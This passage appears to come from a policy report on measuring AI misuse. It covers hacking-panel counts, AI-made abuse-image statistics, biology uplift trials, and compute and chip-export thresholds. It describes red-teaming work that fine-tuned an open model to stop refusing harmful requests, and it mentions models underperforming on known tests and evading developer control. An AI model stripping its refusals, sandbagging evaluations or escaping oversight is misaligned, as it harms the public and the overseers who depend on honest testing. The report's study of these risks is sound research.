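Some researchers have instead searched the internet for computers running the frameworks. Their results differ a great deal:

- Over 1,600 Artex control panels were visible in early November.
- A search of data from 1 June to 24 November found 8,427, of which 7,596 first appeared after the developer had withdrawn the software.
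- A count of all such frameworks, including Artex, found 10,848 services on 8,105 machines.

The first figure is close to a stock, because it covers panels that were online at about the same time. The second counts every panel that appeared over almost six months, including any that have since gone offline. The third, from Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, covers several programs and can count one machine more than once. Plotting 1,600 and 8,427 on the same graph would show a fivefold increase that might not have happened.

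These counts include panels run by security researchers and red teams as well as by attackers. Many of the researchers and red teams presumably installed Artex in October because they had read about it. The searches also miss any copies behind a firewall. In the second count, 90% of the panels appeared after the withdrawal, so removing the original did not stop the spread, but we can't tell how much of the growth was criminal.

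Even the number of break-ins may be a poor guide to the harm. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* describes a US company that contacted its hackers to accept their demands, only for them to ask it to wait until they had the capacity to deal with it. They had enough AI to break into more companies than they could extort, so more chips or better models would have added little to their income until they automated the negotiations or hired more people.

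### One year of abuse images, counted four ways

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed. It has monitored AI-made material since early 2023. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that its analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos in 2025, which was 14% more than in 2024. Other announcements from the charity about the same year contain very different growth rates, because they count different things:

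| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and videos together | About 7,040 | 8,029 | +14% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,440 | +26,362% |
| Still images | About 7,030 | About 4,590 | −35% |
| Reports that contained AI material | 193 | 491 | +154% |

The figures for videos come from the Irish Examiner's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026), and the percentage comes from the IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026). The figures for reports come from the IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The row for still images is the totals minus the videos, using a slightly later count of 3,443 videos from Jacques's *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online* (2026).

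All four growth rates can be correct. The percentage rise in videos is so large because only 13 were found in 2024, and one more that year would have lowered it by almost 2,000 points. The number of images depends heavily on a few large collections. If all the material came from the reports in the last row, the average report contained about 36 items in 2024 and 16 in 2025. Finding a single folder of 1,000 images can raise the year's total by an eighth.

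The four figures range from a fall of a third to a 260-fold rise, so whether the problem seems to have grown with the stock of AI depends on which one is used. The stock of chips roughly tripled that year. None of the figures rose at a similar rate, although the number of reports came closest.

The switch from pictures to videos is more informative than any of the totals. More chips, or more open models of the same quality, should have made both easier to produce. Instead, the number of pictures fell and the number of videos rose sharply, which looks more like the effect of video generators becoming good enough to make realistic material. If so, misuse followed the best available tool for the purpose, though the figures don't show whether that tool was open or closed. Another possible explanation is that analysts spent more of their time looking for videos.

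Still images have since increased again. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI-made images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The 40% understates the growth because it compares six months with twelve. At the 2025 rate, the IWF would have found about 2,256 images in half a year, so it was finding them 2.8 times as fast. The headline about videos, by contrast, made a rise from a tiny base sound like a trend.

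AI-made material is still a small part of the IWF's work. Of the 312,030 reports of abuse images it confirmed in 2025, 491 (about 0.16%) included AI material. This percentage is a poor measure of the harm to a child whose face appears in one of the videos, but it is so small that reports with AI material could double without visibly changing the total.

### Children who report fake images

The IWF and the helpline Childline also run Report Remove, through which children can ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken offline. According to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, 420 reports in the first half of 2026 concerned images that the child believed to be fake, compared with 397 in the whole of 2025, so the rate roughly doubled. Some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software rather than AI.

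These figures are useful because they come from victims rather than analysts' searches, but they include only children who know about the service and feel able to use it. A good campaign in schools could double the number of reports in a year even if the number of fakes made stayed the same. Still, both counts rose in the first half of 2026, and because they have different weaknesses, together they are stronger evidence of a real increase than either would be alone.

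The number of downloadable models that people have adapted to make sexual images partly measures misuse rather than supply, which limits what a comparison with these reports can show. Some people retrain an open model to depict one person, so each new victim can add a model to the total. The number of models and the number of victims would then rise together, even if the underlying general-purpose models were the same and no easier to adapt.

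### Harm from a closed service

In early 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to make sexualised and violent images of real people without their consent. Hughes and colleagues write that Grok's image generator had been explicitly promoted as allowing sexual content with very few restrictions. The episode led to calls for a ban on X.

Users already had accounts on a popular website, and the company that controlled the model let them do it, so they didn't have to download a model, remove its safeguards or find a machine to run it. In this report's terms, they were licensed users of a closed model. The company had changed its decision about what its service would produce, while the world's stock of chips was much the same as a month earlier.

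People could get similar images before this. Hughes and colleagues quote a 2023 forum advert that offered them for a dollar each. But buyers had to find and pay a seller who had the skill to make them. The researchers think this market shows that safeguards on the main services had been at least partly working, because nobody would pay for something that a popular chatbot made for free. They suggest tracking the price over time to measure how well safeguards work, though the price would also fall if chips became cheaper or more sellers entered the market.

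The Grok episode is evidence against using the number of open models to predict this kind of misuse, but it doesn't show that open models are harmless. Altered open image generators remain the most common tools for making sexual images of children. The provider of a closed service can also stop it from producing such images for everyone at once, which the developer of an open model can't do. But as long as a popular closed service has no effective limits, withholding a similar open model would prevent little of this harm, because most people who wanted the images would have an easier source.

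### Records that also measure attention

Every count of AI misuse depends on people noticing it, connecting it with AI and telling somebody. If H is the number of harmful acts, d the share that anyone notices, a the share of those that they link to AI, and r the share of those that they report, then

reports = H × d × a × r.

Suppose there are 1,000 harmful acts in a year. People notice half of them, link 20% of those to AI, and report 40% of the acts they link to AI, which makes 40 reports. The next year there are 1,100 acts, and people again notice half. After a lot of news about AI crime, they link 50% of those to AI and report 60% of the acts they link, which makes 165 reports. Reports have roughly quadrupled, while the number of harmful acts rose by 10%.

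People can also wrongly blame AI for incidents. TechRadar describes a series of recent outages that affected Microsoft's services, banks and US air traffic control. Many people blamed AI attacks, but the outages seem to have happened because organisations feared such attacks and rushed out software updates. An AI incident database that relied on the first news stories would have recorded several attacks that never took place.

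Counts from databases of this kind are hard to interpret even for events that did happen. The editors usually work from press coverage and have to decide what counts as one incident. They could enter the Grok episode once, once for each victim who spoke to a journalist, or once for each image. They may record a small fraud in a month with little other news but not in a month when newspapers are focused on Artex. A rise in the total could therefore mean more harm, more journalists covering the subject, or a change in how the editors divide up events.

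Police complaints come directly from victims, so they depend less on news coverage. But victims often can't tell whether AI was involved, for example in writing a scam email. If a police force adds an AI checkbox to its online form, the number of recorded AI crimes will jump from zero even if the number of actual crimes hasn't changed. Total fraud losses would be a safer measure, although they would include fraud that doesn't involve AI.

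A single company can also change the total at a clearing house that takes reports from technology companies. Suppose a developer checks the huge collections of web pages and pictures that it uses to train its models, and reports every known abuse image it finds. If the clearing house files these reports under AI because an AI developer found the images in training data, the number of AI-related reports could rise tenfold in a year, with 90% of them coming from that one company. Yet the images might be twenty years old and made without AI. To learn whether people were using AI to produce more abuse images, an analyst would have to exclude that company's reports.

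## Harms too rare to count

Counts of hacking and abuse images have many flaws, but they record harms that have happened. Nobody appears to have used AI to help carry out a biological attack that killed thousands of people. An analyst would therefore record zero such attacks in every period, and couldn't correlate them with the stock of chips or open models because the count never varies.

### What quiet years rule out

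It would be a mistake to conclude from the zeros that the risk is tiny. Suppose attacks happen independently of each other, at an average rate of r a year. The chance of n years without one is e<sup>−rn</sup>. To find the highest rate that n quiet years still allow, statisticians usually ask which rate would produce such a quiet run only 5% of the time:

e<sup>−rn</sup> = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n.

The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3/n on the yearly rate of attacks after n years without one. After three such years the bound is one attack a year, and few people expected attacks to be more common than that. Thirty years without an attack would lower the bound to one a decade. Ruling out a rate of one attack in a thousand years would take 3,000 years without an attack.

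Comparing the years before and after a release doesn't help either. If a new open model tripled the rate from 0.1% to 0.3% a year, the chance of seeing no attack in the next three years would fall only from 99.7% to 99.1%.

The rule also assumes a constant rate, but the models of 2023 were much weaker than today's, so the years without an attack since then provide little evidence about current models. GLM-5.2 has been public for about half a year, and that period alone gives an upper bound of six attacks a year.

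### What the models know

Researchers instead measure whether AI helps with safe tasks that stand in for the steps towards an attack. A model's knowledge is the easiest thing to test. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three computer-based biology tasks, and every agent outperformed the median expert on all three.

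Open models do well too. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's new open model, Beam, with 12 other open models on 100 questions about practical laboratory work. All 13 scored between 48% and 61%, while the median expert scored below 31%, even though the experts answered only questions suited to their own fields. One of the 13, gpt-oss-120b, has been free to download since August 2025.

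*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested whether novices, who might not know what to ask a model, could still benefit from its knowledge. They worked only on computers. Their accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with AI, about three and a half times as high. The paper describes this as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio.

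### Novices in a laboratory

Uplift is the measured gain in a person's success from using AI. Hands-on trials of it used to be tiny. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two from 2025, with eight and ten participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest public trial so far, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran at the nonprofit Active Site.

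Researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading closed models of summer 2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks, from measuring liquids accurately to growing cells. The three core tasks modelled virus production without using a dangerous virus.

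Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. However, the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have lowered the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

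The trial was also less sensitive than its size suggests. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success.

One explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on manual skill, which a chatbot can't easily teach. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks and found that the models had often been wrong. In one core task, 60 people got as far as requesting materials, but only 29 used an approach that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. If better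 advice had given all 60 a workable approach and the same share had succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. The calculation is optimistic about the novices, because those with poor plans may also have had poor hands-on skills. Still, the trial is weak evidence about what a novice could do with a current model. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) also warns against treating people's lack of laboratory experience as a safeguard.

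### Open models without their refusals

Testing an open model as released may teach a developer little about the version an attacker would use. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore tried to make OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could before the company published it. They assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars.

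They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, until it almost never refused. This did not noticeably reduce its general abilities. They then trained it further on biology and, separately, on hacking. In biology, the altered model did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and worse on the rest. It was generally a little better than the open models already available. OpenAI used these tests to judge that the model stayed below its "High" thresholds, and the results contributed to the decision to publish.

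Wallace and colleagues may have overstated how much gpt-oss added, because they did not alter the rival open models in the same way, as an attacker could have. Their result also applies only to the training methods of 2025, and anyone who saved the weights can try better methods on them later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) agrees that a worst-case assessment has to include malicious fine-tuning, but says it is unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

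The closest recent successor is Reflection's November 2026 study of Beam, though its account of the biology tests doesn't mention a version trained to stop refusing. Beam refused about 65% of high-risk biology requests, a higher share than 11 of the 12 other models, but an attacker could probably undo this with fine-tuning. Beam rarely refused on the knowledge tests, so removing its refusals might not raise those scores much.

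Reflection also ran a small trial in which 20 people without a science background had five hours to write a plan for a dangerous biological project. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. An expert scored the plans, and nobody did any laboratory work. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

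Reflection's trial had ten people per model, too few to support its conclusion that neither model gives novices material help. Even if all ten Kimi users had scored zero, the true share of people who could write a partly workable plan might have been as high as 26% (1 − 0.05<sup>1/10</sup>), and one of them scored 56. The trial also had no internet-only group. But it compared a new open model with one that people could already download, which is the right comparison for judging the marginal risk of a release. Active Site's trial was much larger but compared AI with no AI.

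### People, access and success

To use such results in a risk estimate, an analyst has to combine them with numbers that no trial measures. A simple version is

expected attacks a year = I × A × P,

where I is the number of people who would try in a year, A is the chance that one of them has access to a capable model, and P is the chance of success with it. Some people might succeed without AI, so a fuller version is

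I × [A × P + (1 − A) × P<sub>0</sub>],

where P<sub>0</sub> is the chance of success without the model. In this invented example, 50 people a year try, 20% of them have access, and the chance of success is 0.1% with the model and 0.01% without it. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above:

| Change | Expected attacks a year |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.014 |
| A developer publishes the weights, and access rises to 80% | 0.041 |
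| Developers publish ten more models of the same quality | 0.041 |
| A better open model triples the chance of success | 0.121 |
| News of an attack doubles the number of people who try | 0.242 |

A larger stock of open models can raise A, but only until nearly everyone who wants a capable model has one. A better model raises P. More chips might slightly raise A for models too large for a home computer, and could raise P later if a developer used them to train a stronger open model. Neither stock directly changes I, which is probably the hardest of the three to estimate. If an analyst's range for I runs from 5 to 500 and the range for P from 0.01% to 1%, the product can vary by a factor of 10,000.

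Uplift trials provide evidence about the ratio of P to P<sub>0</sub>, but completing a few laboratory tasks is only part of an attack. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials for its trial, and participants didn't have to join the tasks into one project. The trial didn't cover people with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in this kind of laboratory work, organised groups, or anyone who kept trying for longer than eight weeks. It also couldn't measure whether someone planning a real attack would be caught.

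Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters and experts to look beyond the trial and estimate the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. It fell to 0.2% among the 65 who answered again after seeing the trial's results.

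The forecasters also considered imaginary future trials. Their median was 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. These answers are close to a straight line:

risk ≈ 0.2% + 0.02 × (share of novices who succeed).

At a success rate of 5%, the second term is 0.1%, so about two thirds of the risk would remain even if no novice could succeed. That makes sense, because the question included laboratory accidents, and trained scientists or governments could also cause an outbreak. A fivefold rise in novices' success rate would only slightly more than double the total risk, by these forecasters' estimates.

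The essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, written after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, gives a much more alarming estimate. It estimates that open models able to help amateurs significantly with biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average. Most of this comes from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the essay says killed about 30 million people. An extra 0.1% chance of that each year would mean 30,000 deaths a year on average, so the rest must come from a somewhat higher chance or from worse pandemics. The essay acknowledges that the result depends heavily on how many moderately competent people would try. Even a lifetime without such a pandemic could not confirm or refute an estimate like this.

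### Who has to prove what

People who accept this evidence can still disagree about what to do while it is so thin. Some favour precaution because a developer can't take a release back. Özcan and colleagues want safety assurances before developers publish powerful open models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that the threshold at which test results trigger concern should be lower for open models than for closed ones. Some of them work at Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, so this view isn't confined to opponents of open models.

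But precaution needs some limit. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If Krueger is right, a rule requiring proof of safety would block every release, including harmless ones.

Others want evidence of marginal risk before anyone restricts a model, because restrictions also have drawbacks. Tse and colleagues list benefits of open weights, including independent safety research, private use on local machines, and tools that defenders can adapt. The 2025 essay even argues against campaigning to block the models it predicts will kill 100,000 people a year, because its author thinks they would help outside researchers reduce a larger danger, the loss of human control over AI.

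Waiting for evidence is risky because today's trials would often miss a real effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 5% to 10%, a trial would need about 430 people in each group, more than five times as many as Active Site recruited. Until someone runs a trial that large, "no significant uplift" is a poor reason to publish a model that is clearly more capable than any already public. The case for precaution is much weaker for Beam. If Reflection's scores are right, people could already download a dozen models with similar knowledge, so withholding Beam would have barely changed A or P.

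## How thresholds on compute, chips and weights are justified

Governments can't run a trial with 860 volunteers on every new model before deciding which developers to regulate, so most have set numerical thresholds instead. A training-compute threshold applies to the number of operations a developer used to train one model. A stock-level threshold applies to a total, such as the chips in a country or the best weights already public.

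### Thresholds for a single model

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer must then test the model, protect it against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Publishing the weights doesn't exempt a developer from these duties. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the rule as in force.

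In the United States, an October 2023 executive order set a higher threshold, requiring developers to report on models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's legislature passed a bill with the same threshold in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) quotes his objection that the state should perhaps look at a system's actual risks rather than at the cost and number of computations. A year after the veto, he signed a narrower law, Senate Bill 53, that still uses 10<sup>26</sup>, as does New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025.

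The official reasons for these laws are to prevent both misuse and loss of control. The EU act's preamble mentions models that help with weapons and cyberattacks, as well as models that escape human oversight. California's law addresses catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, including when a model evades its developer's control. Rivalry between countries has little to do with either law.

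Those reasons don't explain why the number should be 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Both seem to be based on the models that existed at the time. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train. The EU set its threshold at about half that, which covered the best models of the day, while the US set its threshold at about five times that, aiming at the next generation. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above the EU's threshold and none known to be above the American one.

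### The case for counting operations

A developer knows its planned training compute before it spends the money, but nobody can test what a model can do until the model exists. The company from the earlier example, running 10,000 chips for 100 days, would use about 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. It could work out in advance that the EU's rule would apply, and that 16 more days of training would take it past California's threshold too.

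*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives several other reasons to use compute. More compute reliably reduces a model's prediction errors and usually improves its practical abilities, though less smoothly. Developers would find it hard to use much less compute without getting a worse model. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $70 million to $290 million to train. The vetoed California bill would have applied only if the compute cost over $100 million, which would have kept smaller firms out of its scope as prices fell.

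Capability tests measure danger more directly than compute does. But two competent teams can reach different results, a developer can train a model to do badly on a known test, and failing to find a dangerous ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it. The article therefore recommends using compute as a first filter and then testing the capabilities of models that exceed the threshold.

Compute may be harder to check than this suggests. The article argues that outsiders could verify a developer's figure, for example from cloud companies' billing records. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on what developers report, with no independent technical way of confirming it. Chips that securely count their own operations would help, but by one estimate they would take 18 months to four years to develop and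 another four years to become common.

### Hooker's objection

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker thinks the relationship between training compute and risk is too unstable to base regulation on. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari summarises her view that more compute doesn't always mean more risk, and that much of a model's ability depends on how people use it after training. Many techniques greatly improve a model without adding to its count of training operations.

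Defenders of thresholds mostly accept this but reply that an imperfect filter is acceptable if regulators can correct it. The European Commission can designate a model below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold, and it can also change the threshold.

It is less clear whether the threshold should go up or down. Erben and colleagues, whose proposal Ansari describes in the hardware paper, want the EU to raise it to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP because the compute used for leading models has been doubling about every six months. But better algorithms have the same effect as doubling a developer's compute every nine months. After three years, that is a 16-fold gain (2<sup>36/9</sup>), so a model trained with about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could do what had taken 10<sup>26</sup>. A regulator worried about unknown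 dangers in the newest models should raise the threshold, but if the concern is a known ability, such as breaking into company networks, the regulator should lower it.

The second worry is more relevant to misuse by people who download models. They usually can't get the newest closed model, and a threshold that rises with the frontier would gradually stop covering models that are already good enough for their purposes.

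### Loopholes and patches

Pistillo and Villalobos support thresholds but describe four ways to get a better model without crossing one:

| Technique | What it can do | Proposed patch |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Raises performance by about 2% once it uses 14.4% of the original training compute | Count fine-tuning above 15% of the original compute |
| Reusing an existing model, for example by distillation | Saves up to about 90% of the compute | Allow for a saving of up to ten times |
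| Expanding a smaller trained model | Saves 20% to 76% | Allow for that saving |
| Using more inference | Cuts training compute by about 100 times, for 100 to 1,000 times more inference | Take inference into account |

Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train a model on a stronger model's answers. A regulator applying the full tenfold allowance would treat it as a 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP model, well above California's threshold. If the developer had instead expanded a smaller model and saved 76% of the compute, 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would be enough to match a model trained from scratch with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

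These patches give up some of the simplicity that made compute attractive. Estimates of the compute savings vary a good deal, and Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that they come from experiments designed for other purposes. A regulator would also have to know which techniques the developer had used, and a company that distilled a competitor's model through thousands of false accounts is unlikely to disclose that.

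### Ord's objection about inference

The fourth loophole is the hardest to close because the extra compute comes after training. A model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is below every threshold so far. By Ord's rule of thumb, it would perform like a model trained with 10<sup>24 + 0.7 × 4</sup>, or about 6 × 10<sup>26</sup>, FLOP if it used 10,000 times the usual inference compute. Ansari found that the thresholds in the EU act and the revoked US order did not mention inference.

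One reply is that many techniques stop helping well before inference compute is increased 10,000 times. But Ord points out that laboratories keep finding better techniques, and that OpenAI's o3 was still improving with 10,000 times the compute of the company's smallest reasoning model. As a possible fix, Ord suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. That would be more complicated, and many more models would be near the threshold. Counting the inference itself would be harder still, because the same model could be under or over the limit depending on what its user asked it to do.

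This loophole is more useful to a company or a government than to most criminals. An ordinary attempt at a simulated attack costs $46, so an attempt with 10,000 times the inference would cost $460,000.

### Chip quotas for countries

The clearest example of a stock-level threshold is the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office. It sorted countries into three groups. Companies from the United States and 18 allies could mostly buy advanced chips without a licence, while China and other arms-embargoed countries stayed under a near-ban. Each remaining country had a quota of 790 million units of "total processing performance" for 2025 to 2027. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls* puts this at about 50,000 chips, or 15,800 units per chip, the rating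 of an H100.

The national quota didn't limit a country's total stock of chips. A company that met strict security standards could get its own allowance in each country, starting at about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 and reaching about 320,000 in 2027. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, these chips didn't count against that quota. A country with three such companies could therefore have had about 1 million H100s in 2027, 20 times its quota.

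The official reasons were partly about misuse. The bureau wrote that advanced models could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction and could support powerful cyberattacks. It added that every export increased the risk of theft or diversion, and that national security required the United States to stay ahead in AI. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) was more open about rivalry and called for the world's AI to run "on American rails".

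The company allowances had a more specific basis than most thresholds. The bureau estimated how large a cluster developers would need to train the most advanced models, then set the allowances about 12 months behind that estimate. The lag is a way to keep other countries' developers from catching up, but it looks weak as protection against misuse. Open models were only about four months behind the most advanced ones in 2026, so a criminal could download a better model than a company could train within its allowance.

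A separate exception let any buyer outside the embargoed countries import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence if the seller notified the bureau. A ransomware gang using a front company could have bought hundreds of times as many chips as it needed.

Chips that owners lost or resold also stopped counting towards the quota. If thieves took 1,000 chips from a warehouse, the country could import 1,000 more, even though the stolen chips still worked. The official total would therefore have excluded the chips that had reached unlicensed actors.

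None of this was tested, because exporters didn't have to comply until 15 May 2025, and the Commerce Department announced on 12 May that it would rescind the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that the department told its officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime.

### Closed weights and the best open model

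The framework also required a licence to send certain model weights abroad. It covered closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and outside the allied countries the bureau would normally refuse. It exempted all published weights, along with any closed model weaker than the best published one. If C is a closed model's training compute and C<sub>open</sub> is the compute needed to train a model as good as the best open one, the rule applied when

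C > max(10<sup>26</sup>, C<sub>open</sub>).

Of these rules, only this one depends on the capability of the best public model. The bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if they could download a better one. The rule would also have covered fewer closed models as open models improved. With open models four months behind, a leading closed model would have left the rule's scope about four months after release.

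The bureau gave two reasons for setting the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. First, weaker models were already stored all over the world, so controlling them would be pointless. Second, government experts agreed that the next generation of models would make dangerous activities significantly easier. The bureau warned that a terrorist group with stolen weights could gain permanent access to everything the model could do.

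The same is true of a terrorist group that downloads an open model. The bureau knew this but exempted open weights because it judged that, for the time being, their benefits outweighed their risks. It noted that small research groups and companies relied on open models, and that the best of these were less powerful than the best closed ones. That was a reasonable judgement about marginal risk in January 2025. But the rule therefore protected against theft of closed weights, of which there are no well-documented cases at the frontier, without restricting the open weights that attackers were already using.

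### Half of American sales

The most important volume cap of 2026 limits a product's total shipments to China and Macau to 50% of its shipments to customers in the United States. The cap is part of a rule in the Federal Register (2026) of 15 January that lets exporters apply to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau. Officials judge each application individually instead of normally refusing.

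If Nvidia sold 1 million H200s to American customers, it could sell up to 500,000 to China. An H200 does about as many operations per second as an H100, so these sales would add about 50% to the roughly 1 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to Chinese companies. The cap would double if American sales doubled, so a limit of this kind can't keep China's stock below any level at which misuse becomes more likely.

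The official aim of the rule's numerical threshold is to preserve American technological superiority and make sure that American customers don't have to wait for chips, not to predict misuse. The part of the rule that matters most for misuse sets no numerical threshold. It requires buyers to screen their own customers to stop unauthorised people from using the chips remotely, and it requires applicants to list remote users in China, Russia, North Korea and five other places.

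### Clusters in treaty proposals

People who want an international pause in AI development have proposed limits on clusters (groups of chips connected to work together). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites figures of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second for a cluster and 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for a training run. The revoked US order used the first figure, combined with a minimum network speed, to decide which clusters had to be reported. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second per chip, that figure corresponds to 100,000 chips.

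The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, published a much stricter draft treaty in November 2025. The treaty would put any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents under international monitoring and ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

Both proposals mention misuse, but their main concern is loss of control. That explains why Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer compute to capability tests, which can only check for dangers that somebody has thought of. They would use tests to adjust the threshold. An expert panel could lower it whenever a model reached a given score with less compute than earlier models had needed.

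### Which rules reach unlicensed actors

| Rule or proposal | Number | Main concern | Effect on unlicensed actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP per model | Misuse and loss of control | Indirect, through developers |
| California and New York laws | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP per model | Misuse and loss of control | Indirect, through developers |
| Diffusion Framework, chips | About 50,000 H100s per country | Misuse and rivalry | Indirect and weak |
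| Diffusion Framework, weights | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, or the best open model if higher | Misuse and rivalry | None on downloaders, indirect on thieves |
| January 2026 chip rule | 50% of US shipments | Rivalry | Indirect, mainly through checks on remote users |
| Pause proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second per cluster | Loss of control | Indirect, through fewer new models |
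| MIRI's draft treaty | 16 H100-equivalents per cluster | Loss of control | Direct for some large private set-ups |

The thresholds for single models could affect open weights more than any other rules already passed, because they apply to the developer before release, while it can still decide not to publish. Their effect depends on what the developer finds and what the law then requires. A company can test a model, document the risks and publish it anyway, unless a regulator can show that the company's precautions were inadequate.

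MIRI's limit is the only one low enough to affect a hacker who rents hardware for an attack. Kimi K3 needs at least eight GB300s, each with more than twice the peak speed of an H100, so running a private copy would exceed the limit of 16 H100-equivalents. But the hacker could stay below the limit by switching to the best open model that fits on an ordinary server with eight H100s, which is only about 10 points behind the top model. None of these rules would affect the fraudster with a stolen login unless they forced the provider to shut down or tighten its security. The Diffusion Framework explicitly placed no new restrictions on using models through apps or programming interfaces.

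### What would justify a number

For preventing misuse, 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would be a better threshold than 10<sup>25</sup> if harm, or uplift in a safe test, rose sharply between the two. Suppose researchers gave novices models trained with different amounts of compute, and the share who completed a set of laboratory tasks was 5% with models trained on 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, 6% at 10<sup>25</sup> and 25% at 10<sup>26</sup>. That result would be evidence for a threshold somewhere above 10<sup>25</sup>.

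The threshold should still be set below the point where the jump occurs. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that changes made after training can improve a model as much as using 5 to 30 times more training compute would. To cover models that someone could later improve to the level of 10<sup>26</sup>, a regulator would have to set the threshold between about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The article also suggests a lower threshold for open models, because other people can train them further and nobody can recall them.

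Some abilities improve suddenly as training compute increases. Early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps mostly come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. But all-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate for misuse, since an exploit that nearly works doesn't give an attacker access.

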